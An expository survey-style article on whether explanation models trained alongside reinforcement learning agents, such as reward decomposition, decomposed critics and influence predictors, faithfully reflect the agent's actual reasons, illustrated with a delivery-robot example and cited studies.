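# Do explanation models trained alongside reinforcement learning policies report the policy's real reasons?

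## Policies, explanation heads and what it means for a report to be faithful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Such agents play games, steer robots and land simulated spacecraft. In most of them a neural network chooses the actions, and nobody can read the reasons for a choice from the network's weights. Some researchers therefore train an extra model together with the agent and present its output, such as a set of scores, a forecast, a heat map or a sentence, as the explanation. Training a model to give plausible explanations is fairly easy, but whether they match the agent's actual reasons depends a good deal on how the extra model and the agent are connected.

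### The delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction in an office building. A short route leads past an open staircase and a longer one avoids it. At every move the robot is in some state, which includes its position, its load and anything else that affects what happens next. It takes an action, enters a new state and receives a reward, a number set by its designers. A delivery earns 100 points, while a fall loses 200 and ends the trip. On the short route the robot reaches the customer on the fourth move, but on one trip in ten it falls on the second. The long route takes six moves and has no risk of a fall.

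Each move of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the sixth move is worth 100 × 0.9⁵, or 59.0. On the short route, deliveries add 65.6 to the expected return (nine trips in ten, at 100 × 0.9³) and falls subtract 18 (one trip in ten, at 200 × 0.9), leaving 47.6.

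These two totals are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward expected if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. A policy is a function from the agent's observations to its actions. A robot whose policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value takes the longer route.

The robot isn't given the probabilities, so it has to estimate the value of each action from experience. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), the robot adjusts its estimate after each move towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it has just reached. Over many trips, the penalty for the stairs is carried back to the estimates at the junction, but only as part of a sum.

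Many agents divide the work between two networks, or two outputs of one network, as Echchahed and Castro explain in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates future reward, and training uses its estimates to correct the actor. Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic. If the robot acts by comparing Q-values, explaining those values explains its decision. If it has an actor, the values only helped train the actor, so explaining them explains the decision less directly.

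At the junction, the two values, 59.0 and 47.6, are enough for the robot to choose an action, but they explain the choice poorly. They would be the same if there were no staircase and the designers had instead penalized the robot 25.3 discounted points for passing a meeting room. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing game in which the Q-value does not show whether a car swerved to get nearer the goal or to avoid an obstacle. They note that the reward in the video game Dota 2 adds up more than ten quantities, but a typical agent receives only the total. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar robot that loses points near stairs, and they also attribute the difficulty to Q compressing everything the agent expects into a single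 real number.

The agent's forecast can't be recovered from that number either. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) considers an agent with two routes that earn the same reward. The starting point has the same value whichever route the agent expects to follow, so nobody can infer the route from the value. Anyone who wants that information has to collect it while the agent learns. This is the best argument for training an explainer alongside the policy rather than afterwards.

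### Four ways to attach an explainer

An explanation head is an extra output, on the agent's network or a separate one, that learns during the agent's training to describe or explain the agent's behaviour. Surveys often divide explainers into intrinsic ones, where a person can read the policy itself (such as a short list of rules), and post-hoc ones, which are added after training. Explanation heads fit neither category well. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, finds no consensus on how to classify the field. Here it is more useful to sort explainers more crudely, by whether deleting or changing the report would change the agent's next action.

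An explanation model is most loosely attached to the policy when it is a separate network that learns from the agent's experience. Alabdulkarim and colleagues copy every move the agent makes in training to a set of side models, one for each source of reward. Each side model learns how strongly its source bears on each state and action, but none of them guides the agent. The robot would still go the long way if the side model for the stairs were deleted or its output were changed to make the stairs look harmless. It would also have learned the same policy without that side model.

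An explanation head on the agent's own network is more complicated. Deep agents typically pass their observations through shared layers that feed several outputs. Training computes the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the error at those outputs, and uses it to adjust the weights to reduce that error. The explanation head's errors can therefore change layers that the policy also uses, unless the designers use a stop-gradient to keep those errors from reaching the shared layers.

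In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) let gradients from the explanation head reach the policy. Their agent had to pick the odd one out among several objects, and in one experiment the right object stood out in colour, shape and texture all at once. The agent also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features. In a later test, where a different object stood out in each feature, the agent chose the one that stood out in the explained feature more than 85% of the time. The explanations had clearly changed which policy the agent learned. But the agent needs no explanations at test time, and the policy does not take the head's output as input, so deleting or garbling an explanation would not change the next action.

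A stop-gradient removes even the head's influence on the policy's training. An, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Wiring Matters* on a robot-arm policy that learns by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement, though the problem of how to connect the head to the policy is the same. Their head predicts where the gripper will next make contact. The policy succeeded on 93.1% of tasks without a head, but on only 85.5% when the head's gradients flowed into the shared layers. The stop-gradient protected the policy but left the head, in their words, an "isolated observer".

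Designers who want the report to affect the decision can make the policy compute its decision from the report. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) do this in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. One network predicts named features of the future, and a second function computes the Q-value from those predictions alone: Q(s, a) = C(F(s, a)), where F is the list of predictions and C the function that combines them. They argue that a difference between predictions cannot soundly explain a preference if the agent may not use the predictions. For the delivery robot, F might hold the number of moves until delivery and the chance of a fall. Without F, the robot has no Q-values to compare and cannot decide. Setting the chance of a fall to zero raises the short route's Q-value to 72.9, so the robot turns towards the stairs. A smaller edit, from 10% to 8%, raises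 it only to 52.7, and the robot keeps to the long route. An unchanged action therefore does not prove that the report has no effect on the decision, because the edit may have been too small to reverse the ranking.

The remaining design feeds the report back to the agent as an input. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, describe an agent with a memory, from which a head produces a report at each step. Adding that report to the next observation puts it on the causal path, meaning that the agent computes its actions with the report as an input, so changing the report can change an action. The agent may not depend on the report, however, because it still has the memory that the report came from. The report adds almost no new information, so training does little to make the agent use it. In their experiments, the simple loop barely helped until they added training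 that forced the agent to depend on the report.

An and colleagues found the same thing when they fed a feature from the head back into the policy through a learned connection. When the connection started at zero strength, it stayed inert, and blanking the feature at run time did not hurt the policy's performance. When it started at random strength, the policy learned to rely on the feature, and success reached 96.2%. The robot's reasons are still hard to read, because the policy receives an intermediate feature rather than the finished contact map. Someone could redraw the map, the only part of the head a person can interpret, without changing how the gripper moves.

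### Plausible reports and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's decision. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible explanations, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. If such a generator were attached to the delivery robot, it would probably produce "I took the long way to avoid the stairs". It would produce the same sentence for the robot whose designers cared about noise, as long as the building had stairs.

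People also sometimes give reasons for choices they did not make. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. The researchers could detect the mismatch only because they had an independent record of the choice.

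Asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore does not test its faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the same is true of asking whether it helps people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users do better, but they have nothing to do with how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the interpretability of models said to be interpretable by design as a claim that needs testing, which applies to bottlenecks too. They doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. Six years later, there is still no settled way to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a field that relies on proxies, each with its own assumptions, whose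 results vary across tasks and models.

Roy and colleagues offer two testable definitions of faithfulness for agents that act. Correlational faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour agrees with the report when nobody intervenes. If the report reads "the stairs are on the left", a faithful robot would behave as if there were stairs on its left. Causal faithfulness is the degree to which behaviour changes to match when somebody changes the report. If an experimenter overwrites the message with "the stairs are on the right", a faithful robot would then avoid the right-hand side.

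A report can score highly on correlational faithfulness and zero on causal faithfulness. The usual explanation head is a decoder, a model that translates the agent's internal state into something a person can read. The report and the action agree because the same internal state drives both, but changing the report does not change the action. Roy and colleagues call causal faithfulness "structurally impossible" for a decoder whose output feeds into nothing else. Such a decoder shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, the robot's memory may record the colour of the walls, and a decoder could read that colour perfectly even if the robot would take the same route whatever the colour.

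A second kind of intervention leaves the report alone and changes the internal state that the report describes. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role that state plays in producing the output. Their example is a language model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A decoder off the causal path can still pass a test like this if the state it names has the effect that the decoder's output implies. Conversely, a robot that obeys an edited message shows that the message can control its behavior. The robot may still have other reasons that the message omits, such as a low battery, so neither kind of intervention can replace the other.

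### What a "reason" may be

The question "Why did the robot take the long way?" has at least three kinds of answer, and a method that is good at giving one kind may be no help with the others.

The reason for a choice may be a source of reward. Deliveries alone favour the short route, 65.6 to 59.0, but the stairs take 18 points off the short route and none off the long one, so the long route scores higher. Juozapaitis and colleagues look for this kind of reason.

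The answer may instead be the future that the agent predicts. Yau and colleagues want explanations in terms of the states an agent expects to pass through, and they explicitly set aside the internal computations behind the Q-value. They cite an estimate from psychology that around 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for which outcomes are intended. An agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action at least as good. If the robot were guaranteed not to fall on the short route, that route would be worth 72.9, more than the long one, so the robot intended to avoid the fall. If the short route were instead guaranteed to take six moves, like the long one, it would only get worse, so the long route's slowness was a side effect.

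The third possibility is the internal state that produced the action. Roy and colleagues try to capture this state with decoders that report an agent's beliefs about its surroundings. They concede that a complete answer might also need the agent's goals, plans and model of the world.

These answers can differ. Suppose that in every building where the robot trained, a strip of red carpet lay in front of the staircase, and its network learned to turn away from red carpet. The long route was still valuable because the stairs lead to lower reward, and the robot still forecasts a fall when it sees the carpet. But the state that controls the wheels responds to the carpet, so in a building without any, the robot may roll straight for the stairs. Only the third answer would have let someone predict this.

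Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, ask designers to state which question an explanation addresses, so that users do not mistake a correlation for a cause. This mistake is particularly hard to prevent when the explanation is a sentence. "I avoided the stairs" could refer to a penalty, a forecast or a perception, and a human listener will supply whatever is missing because, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts, people explain intentional behaviour by what the actor believed and wanted, and cite causes alone only for behaviour they think unintentional.

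## Splitting expected reward into named parts

Sources of reward are the easiest reasons to recover, because designers usually build the reward from parts, one for each thing the agent should achieve or avoid. Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate. The agent still tries to maximise the total, but it learns one Q-value for each part, so a person can see how much of an action's value comes from, for example, deliveries and how much from the risk of a fall.

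The reward is a sum over components c, R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a). Let Q_c(s, a) be the Q-value that counts component c alone. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a) exactly. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) points out that a component may depend on the state in any way, as long as the components are added together at the end. The equation requires every Q_c to describe the same policy, and some popular methods break this condition.

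### Comparing two actions

The delivery robot example now uses rounder numbers to make the method easier to follow. The robot's reward now includes a small penalty for energy use, and even the long route carries a slight risk of a fall.

| | Delivery | Fall | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Short route | 9 | −6 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Long minus short | −3 | +5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

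Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. Each entry is Q_c for the chosen action minus Q_c for the alternative. A positive entry is a reason for the choice and a negative entry is a reason against it. The robot gives up 3 points of delivery value and half a point of energy to gain 5 points of safety.

With ten or more components, the list of differences becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the sum of all the disadvantages. A program finds this set by adding advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that of the disadvantages. The long route's disadvantages add up to 3.5. The advantage from avoiding the fall is 5, so it is sufficient on its own.

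A companion set contains the disadvantages that make every item in the explanation necessary. Suppose another choice had advantages of 5, 4 and 1 and disadvantages of 6 and 2. The explanation consists of the 5 and the 4, because their sum exceeds the disadvantages' total of 8. Without the 4, the remaining 5 would be less than the disadvantage of 6, so the companion set contains only the 6. If the chosen action is better on every component, both sets are empty.

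The number of reasons in an explanation depends on how the designers divided the reward. Suppose they had split the fall penalty into damage to the robot and loss of the parcel, and the difference of 5 became 3 and 2. Neither alone would outweigh 3.5, so the explanation would need both, although the robot's totals and its choice would be the same. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) notes that a reward can be decomposed in infinitely many ways. Designers can also divide each component by time, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) does, to show when the agent expects each reward as well as where it comes from.

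These explanations can surprise the people who built the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to play Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land gently on a pad. Near the pad, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of the rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad, not the crash penalty they had expected to matter most. These shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, governed almost all of the agent's decisions.

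### The next action in the update

After each move, the robot updates the value of every component:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here r_c is the reward of type c, s′ is the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The update differs from ordinary Q-learning only in the choice of a′, the assumed next action. The best action for making deliveries may not be the best for avoiding falls, so the update needs a rule for choosing a′.

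Suppose the next state offers two actions. Action a is worth 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for the hazard, a total of 0. Action b is worth 4 for the goal and 0 for the hazard, a total of 4, so the agent will take b. If both components use the agent's choice, the goal component passes back 4 and the hazard component passes back 0. If each component uses its own best action, the goal component passes back 10, from a, and the hazard component passes back 0, from b. No policy can achieve both of these values, because the agent cannot take both actions.

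The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) of van Seijen and colleagues uses separate maxima to speed up learning, not to produce explanations. Each component typically depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is easier to learn if it can ignore the others. Their agent exceeded human performance at the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They acknowledge that the sum of the separately optimal values generally differs from the true optimal value, and that acting on it need not give the best policy. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell and Zimdars with showing earlier that adding separately learned Q-values is not optimal.

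Having components that add up correctly does not guarantee a good explanation either. In a task where the agent collects fruit on a grid, van Seijen and colleagues got their best results by averaging over all possible next actions instead of taking the maximum. The components then add up exactly, but they describe the future of an agent that moves at random. The real agent picks the action with the highest sum, so its future is quite different.

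Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every component with the action that has the highest total value. They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The usual proof for Q-learning requires every update to be a contraction, which means it shrinks the distance to the correct values. The decomposed update seems to lack this property early in learning, but they show that it becomes a contraction after a finite number of updates. The theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state and does not cover neural networks.

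They then tested the alternatives on a small grid of cliffs, gold, treasure and a monster, where they could calculate the true component values. With the shared action, the learned values were almost exactly right. HRA's were far off, and its agent failed the task. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent kept walking into the wall on its right until the episode ended. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode. The gold component's value for walking into the wall was based on fetching the gold next, while the treasure component's value was based on fetching the treasure next. The sum counted both, so walking into the wall got a higher value than collecting the treasure.

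Juozapaitis and colleagues reasonably warn that such values can make explanations misleading, but how much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The HRA agent walked into the wall because its gold component was too high, and the researchers found the fault by looking at that component. The components accurately described the agent's calculation, even though they wrongly predicted what it would receive. An accurate description of the calculation may be enough for someone debugging the agent, but someone deciding whether to let it carry parcels near a staircase also needs accurate predictions.

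Another rule, decomposed SARSA, uses the action the agent takes next during training, including random exploratory actions. This makes the components too pessimistic about an agent that later stops exploring. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem, which it calls "paranoia", in a strategy game. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. But its component for damage to friendly units was strongly negative for many attacks on enemies, because the agent had sometimes hit friendly units at random while exploring.

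### When the parts decide the action

If an agent adds up the components for each action and picks the action with the highest total, the components help cause its choice. Without the fall component, the delivery robot would value the long route at 5 and the short one at 8.5, so it would head for the stairs. This is an advantage over the side models of Alabdulkarim and colleagues, which the agent never uses.

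The size of a component can still be a poor guide to its importance. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a robot arm to pick up objects of a given shape in a given order of colours. Their method learns one component for colour and one for shape, and updates both using the same next action. When asked simply why the robot picked an object, it names the component with the highest value. In their example, the robot chose a point on a blue cube that scored 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, so the method would name colour. But the closest rival, another point on a blue cube, scored 0.577 for colour and 0.426 for shape. The rival was slightly better on colour, so the robot's choice depended on shape. The method also offers reward differences, which avoid this mistake, and uses a language model to turn the numbers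 into sentences. The sentences are easier to read but contain no further evidence about the policy.

Watching what the agent does can't confirm a split either. Suppose the delivery robot's learned values for the long route were 2 points too high for delivery and 2 points too low for falls. The totals and the robot's choices would stay the same, but the differences would be −1 for delivery and +3 for falls instead of −3 and +5. Finding such an error requires comparing each component with the rewards of that type that the agent later receives.

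Researchers who made this comparison found errors. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw large positive values for rewards that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed in Lunar Lander. They traced the error to Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights, which had produced small positive values early in training. Later updates fed those values back into the estimates and amplified them. MacGlashan and colleagues found that predictions for the crash penalty stayed near zero, and were sometimes positive, after an agent had learned to land. Forcing the predictions to stay negative didn't change how well the agent learned, but it made the predictions easier to interpret. An explanation based on the uncorrected predictions could have presented a crash as a benefit to the agent.

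### Decomposed critics

Agents that control continuous quantities, such as the thrust of an engine, cannot list every action and compare the sums, so they usually have an actor and a critic. MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic by giving it one output for each reward component and training each output on its own component. They add the outputs whenever they use the critic to correct the actor.

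MacGlashan and colleagues applied this decomposition to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, and treated that bonus as one more component. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component made the total too low and hurt performance, so they instead used all the components from whichever critic had the lower total. Combined with a method that reconciles conflicting gradients, this version slightly outperformed ordinary SAC across eight control tasks, so designers can use a decomposed critic without losing performance.

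If the delivery robot worked this way, however, deleting the critic's fall component after training would not change the robot's route. Deleting it during training could change the policy, because the actor learns from the sum of the components.

MacGlashan and colleagues describe a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling dominated the critic's effect on the actor, and the agent often learned to stand still. When they reduced the weight of that penalty to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the agents made significantly more progress early on. Changing the weight of a named component changed what the policy learned, which is much stronger evidence than a chart. But this evidence is about training, and it cannot show that the finished actor uses anything resembling a fall penalty.

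To measure which components matter, they introduced a score called influence. They calculate the direction in which the critic would push the actor's chosen action, remove one component, and calculate it again. The influence is the size of the change:

I_c = λ ‖∇Q − ∇Q_without c‖

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. Because the components add, the difference is the slope of component c. A component can therefore have a large value but hardly any influence, if the agent would receive about the same amount whatever it did. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for angle, position and velocity kept a large influence throughout training, which agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues found in an agent without an actor.

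A decomposed critic can also be wrong about something the actor does well. MacGlashan and colleagues' Lunar Lander agent landed successfully, but its prediction of the landing reward stayed flat in the last moments, when it should have changed. The simulator gave the reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations did not change in the meantime, so the critic had no information about how long the spacecraft had been on the ground. The prediction improved once the researchers added a feature that counted the time since the spacecraft had stopped moving.

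They also list three limits. The component values describe only the policy the agent has learned, so changing a weight in the sum does not show how an agent trained with the new weight would behave. Some algorithms correct the actor with the rewards it actually obtained and rely less on the critic's estimates, which further weakens the link between the components and the policy. A critic and actor that agreed in training may also disagree when the environment changes.

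### What people learn from the charts

Most user studies of reward decomposition test whether people can identify which rewards an agent prioritises. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities in a driving simulator and in Pac-Man. One driving agent, for example, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right. Participants saw moments from an agent's behaviour, with or without bars for each reward component, and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritised. After screening, the driving study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159.

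The bars significantly improved people's answers in both. For the fast driver, people who saw bars were right 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers picked the moments, against 18% or 26% for people who saw only videos. People's confidence and satisfaction hardly differed between the groups in the driving study, so asking them whether the bars helped would have missed the benefit. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added a short view of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. In two studies, people who saw both this view and the bars understood the agents better than people who saw only one.

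In all of these tasks, the correct answer was a ranking of rewards, and the bars display rewards. Septon and colleagues suspect that the method may have been too well suited to the test. Anderson and colleagues used a broader task, in which 124 participants, none of them computer science students, watched an agent choose targets and then described how it made decisions. Participants who saw reward bars gave significantly better descriptions, and all eight who noticed the agent's paranoia had seen the bars.

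Participants did less well at predicting the agent's next move. Their accuracy varied across situations and did not improve with practice. At three of the fourteen decisions, people who saw both reward bars and heat maps of the agent's input predicted worst, and people who saw no explanation predicted best. Some complained that there was too much information. The bars showed the numbers that the agent added up to make its choice, so the explanation showed part of what caused the choice but still made people worse at predicting it.

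People can also do well when the bars mispredict future rewards. Septon and colleagues write that the values reflect the agent's "true decision-making policy" because the agent learns them in training. But they update each component individually, as van Seijen and colleagues do, so the bars can show rewards that no single policy would collect. Participants could succeed without noticing this, because they only had to tell which reward mattered most, and an inflated bar can still be the tallest. In the Pac-Man study they saw bars for the chosen action only, so they could not have calculated reward differences between actions. The study provides good evidence that the bars help people infer the agent's priorities, but testing faithfulness would require editing a component to see whether the agent changed its action, or comparing the predicted rewards with those the agent received.

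### Parts that a model finds or writes

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) points out that reward decomposition requires designers to build the agent and its reward function for the purpose. This is a practical drawback because many agents receive only a total reward, and some have finished training before anyone asks for an explanation.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to find the components. For each one, the network learns a mask that keeps some features of the state and hides the others, and it predicts a partial reward from what remains. Training pushes the sum of the partial rewards towards the real reward. This alone would permit useless solutions, such as one component that predicts the whole reward while the others always predict zero, so training also favours masks that let little information through and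 overlap as little as possible. A further term keeps the features stable when the researchers disturb parts of the picture that should not matter, such as the displayed score.

The network doesn't name its components. In the game Gopher, where a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, the researchers had to work out by hand, after training, which component had learned the gopher reward. Even a correct name didn't show what a component was responding to. When they examined an agent with known components, the Q-value for filling holes was most sensitive to the scoreboard, which changes only after the farmer has filled a hole.

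To check whether the masks capture what matters, Lu and colleagues compared the agent's decisions on the full state with its decisions on the masked state. The two agreed 84.6% of the time in Gopher and 65.8% in Ms. Pac-Man, where the sources of reward depend on each other because ghosts become edible only after the player eats a power pill. A simpler version, without the terms that keep masks small and separate, reached 88.2% in Ms. Pac-Man, but by the researchers' rough measure its masks kept 93% of the state, compared with 44% for the full version. A mask that hides almost nothing will preserve almost every decision, so the higher score is weak evidence that the masks identify the features the agent needs.

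In another version, the agent learns its Q-values from the masked states, so its decisions depend on the masks. This version must be given the component rewards in advance. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 19.8, against 27.9 for the version that acts on the full state, and its masks picked up more irrelevant objects. It did better on a toy task simple enough for the researchers to know the right answer, and its masks matched the true causes more closely there.

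*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to rewrite the code that calculates the reward so that it returns several named components. In one example, a trained SAC actor controls two pumps to keep the lower two of four connected water tanks at their target levels. The three reward components are penalties for the error in each of those two tanks and for abrupt changes to the pumps. TalkToAgent finds the components' future values by running the actor in a simulator and recording each component at every step.

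If the simulator is accurate, these values avoid the errors caused by separate maxima and by a badly trained critic, because they are computed from what the policy actually goes on to do. But they still have no influence on the actions the policy chooses. The actor learned from the total reward alone, before the language model had written any components, and it never takes the components as input.

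The simulation does not fully support the verbal explanations. When asked what the agent was trying to achieve, the system replied that the agent "sacrifices some control effort in the short term" to bring one tank to its target. The simulation shows a penalty for changing the pumps, followed by a smaller error in the tank, but not that the actor weighed one against the other. An actor that had memorised the same pump settings would produce the same chart and could receive the same explanation.

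Kim and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.7%, but this measures how often the system picks the right kind of explanation for a user's question. They also have a second language model review generated code, but its instructions cover only the alternative policies that users ask about, not the division of the reward. A simple test would check that the new components add up to the original reward at every step. This would catch a missing term, but it would not single out one correct split. The language model could merge the two tanks into a single "tracking error" component and still pass, and users could no longer see that the actor was helping one tank at the expense of the other.

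## Side models trained on the agent's experience, and what agreement with the policy proves

Unlike reward decomposition, side models can explain an agent without changing how it learns. They also play no part in its decisions. Researchers who call them faithful have mostly based that claim on agreement, meaning how often a side model's output matches what the agent does or expects.

### Influence predictors

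Alabdulkarim and colleagues call their side models influence predictors and train one for each source of reward. Each predictor has its own memory of the agent's moves. Before storing a move, the program sets the reward to zero unless it came from that predictor's source, and it removes the minus sign from penalties. The predictor then learns much as a Q-learning agent does, by moving its estimates towards

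U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

U_c is the influence of source c, and |r_c| is the size of the reward from that source.

With the minus sign removed, the predictor treats a fall as a reward and learns how quickly an agent could reach one. If the penalty stayed negative, taking the maximum would give the prediction for a robot that avoids the stairs from the next move on, and the predicted penalty would be close to zero almost everywhere. If a fall counts as 1 point and the discount factor is 0.5, a square one move from a fall has an influence of 1, a square two moves away has 0.5, and a square four moves away has 0.125.

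Each predictor assumes its own best next action, as the components of the Hybrid Reward Architecture do. The robot's policy affects only which moves the predictor learns from, so the stairs predictor measures how close the stairs are rather than how likely the robot is to fall.

Suppose the delivery robot always moves as commanded and can pass the staircase without risk. Its Q-value for the short route then contains no penalty for falling. But the squares beside the staircase still have a high influence, so an explanation based on influence would give the stairs as a reason against that route. That explanation would be wrong for this robot, though it might be right for one that had learned to keep its distance because it sometimes fell while exploring at random. The influence values would be much the same for both robots.

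### From two trajectories to a sentence

A user asks why the agent did one thing and not another, such as going down instead of up. A simulator runs the agent forward from the current state, then returns to that state, forces the agent to take the alternative action, and lets it continue. For each source of reward, the program averages the predictor's highest value in each state along each trajectory. If the two averages are similar, it leaves that source out. Otherwise it puts the difference into a template, using a short description that the designers attached to the reward, such as "fall down stairs". The explanation might be that the agent would "fear falling down the stairs" if it went up, and that going down "feels safer".

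This sentence is based on a difference between two averages, and the mention of fear comes from the template. The averages can also be misleading because they depend on the length of the route. Suppose two routes cross the same two squares beside the stairs. Each of those squares has an influence of 1, and all others have zero. If one route is four squares long and the other is eight, their averages are 0.5 and 0.25. The longer route would "feel safer" even though both pass the stairs in the same way.

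Alabdulkarim and colleagues also tested a more complicated game, Crafter, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. Their agent collects wood, stone and iron, makes tools from them and digs for a diamond. It has 15 predictors, so the program compares only the moves around the decision and names the sources with the most influence there. According to one explanation, the agent "needed wood" and chose a sparse forest, and in the dense forest it would have had to think about its health and zombies. The template fills in the "need" from whichever predictor is highest when the agent chooses.

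These predictors carry information about what will happen next. A task's influence rises until the agent completes it and drops immediately afterwards, so a chart of the values shows the order in which the agent completed the tasks. But the chart would look similar for any agent that completed them in that order, whatever its reasons.

### Agreement with actions and with values

Alabdulkarim and colleagues first measured agreement in MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent had to reach a green square in a room that also contained coloured shapes. Stepping on a dangerous shape lost the agent 1 point and ended the episode. To choose an action using the predictors, they added the influence of the goal, subtracted the influence of the danger, and picked the action with the highest result. The chosen action matched the agent's 72% of the time. A classifier trained to predict the agent's actions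 from the influence values reached 76%.

Agreement was higher where the influences were strong. In states where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, which covered at least a fifth of the environment, the direct combination matched the agent 83% of the time, rising to more than 90% at higher thresholds. Alabdulkarim and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is very high "when decisions are the most important".

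The discount factors suggest a less favorable interpretation. Alabdulkarim and colleagues used 0.99 for the agent and 0.5 for the predictors. A 1-point goal ten moves away is worth 0.91 to the agent, but its influence is only 0.002. So a well-trained predictor's influence exceeds 0.1 only within about four moves of its goal or danger. Any competent agent this close to the goal would walk to it. The goal predictor alone matched the agent every time once its influence reached 0.2. A choice between two long corridors can matter much more to the outcome, but the influences there may be close to zero.

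The researchers also did not compare these figures with those for a simple rule, such as always taking the shortest safe path to the goal. Such a rule might agree with the agent just as often. If so, the 72% would reflect the room's layout and the agent's competence more than anything particular about its policy.

The classifier's 76% is even harder to interpret, because the classifier learned from the agent's own actions. The influence values roughly show where the agent is in relation to the goal and the danger. A classifier can use that position alone to learn what the agent tends to do in each place, without any information about why. For example, the influence of the stairs would have predicted the robot's turns even though the robot was responding to red carpet.

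In Crafter, Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared values as well as actions. They added up the positive influences, subtracted the negative ones, and compared the total with the agent's estimate of its future reward. The error averaged 3.13% over nine runs, which used the same trained agent on the same map and differed only in where the agent started.

The training method partly explains this close match. In Crafter, each predictor had its own critic, which learned from the agent's runs with the same discount factor as the agent, 0.95. Since component values add up to the total, the sum of correctly trained critics should match the agent's critic whatever the actor's reasons are. The small error is good evidence that the predictors learned properly on this map.

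A total can also hide errors in its components. The diamond was worth 50 points, while the other achievements were worth between −1 and 1. When the agent was ten moves from the diamond, the diamond contributed 31.5 points to the total, so a one-point error in another component would have changed the total by only about 3%.

The same predictors matched the agent's actions in Crafter only 73.35% of the time, even though their total was very close to the agent's values. This can happen because many actions have nearly equal values. If one action is worth 7.0 and another 6.9, a 3% error is about 0.2, which is enough to reverse their order. The actor also doesn't compare these values when it acts.

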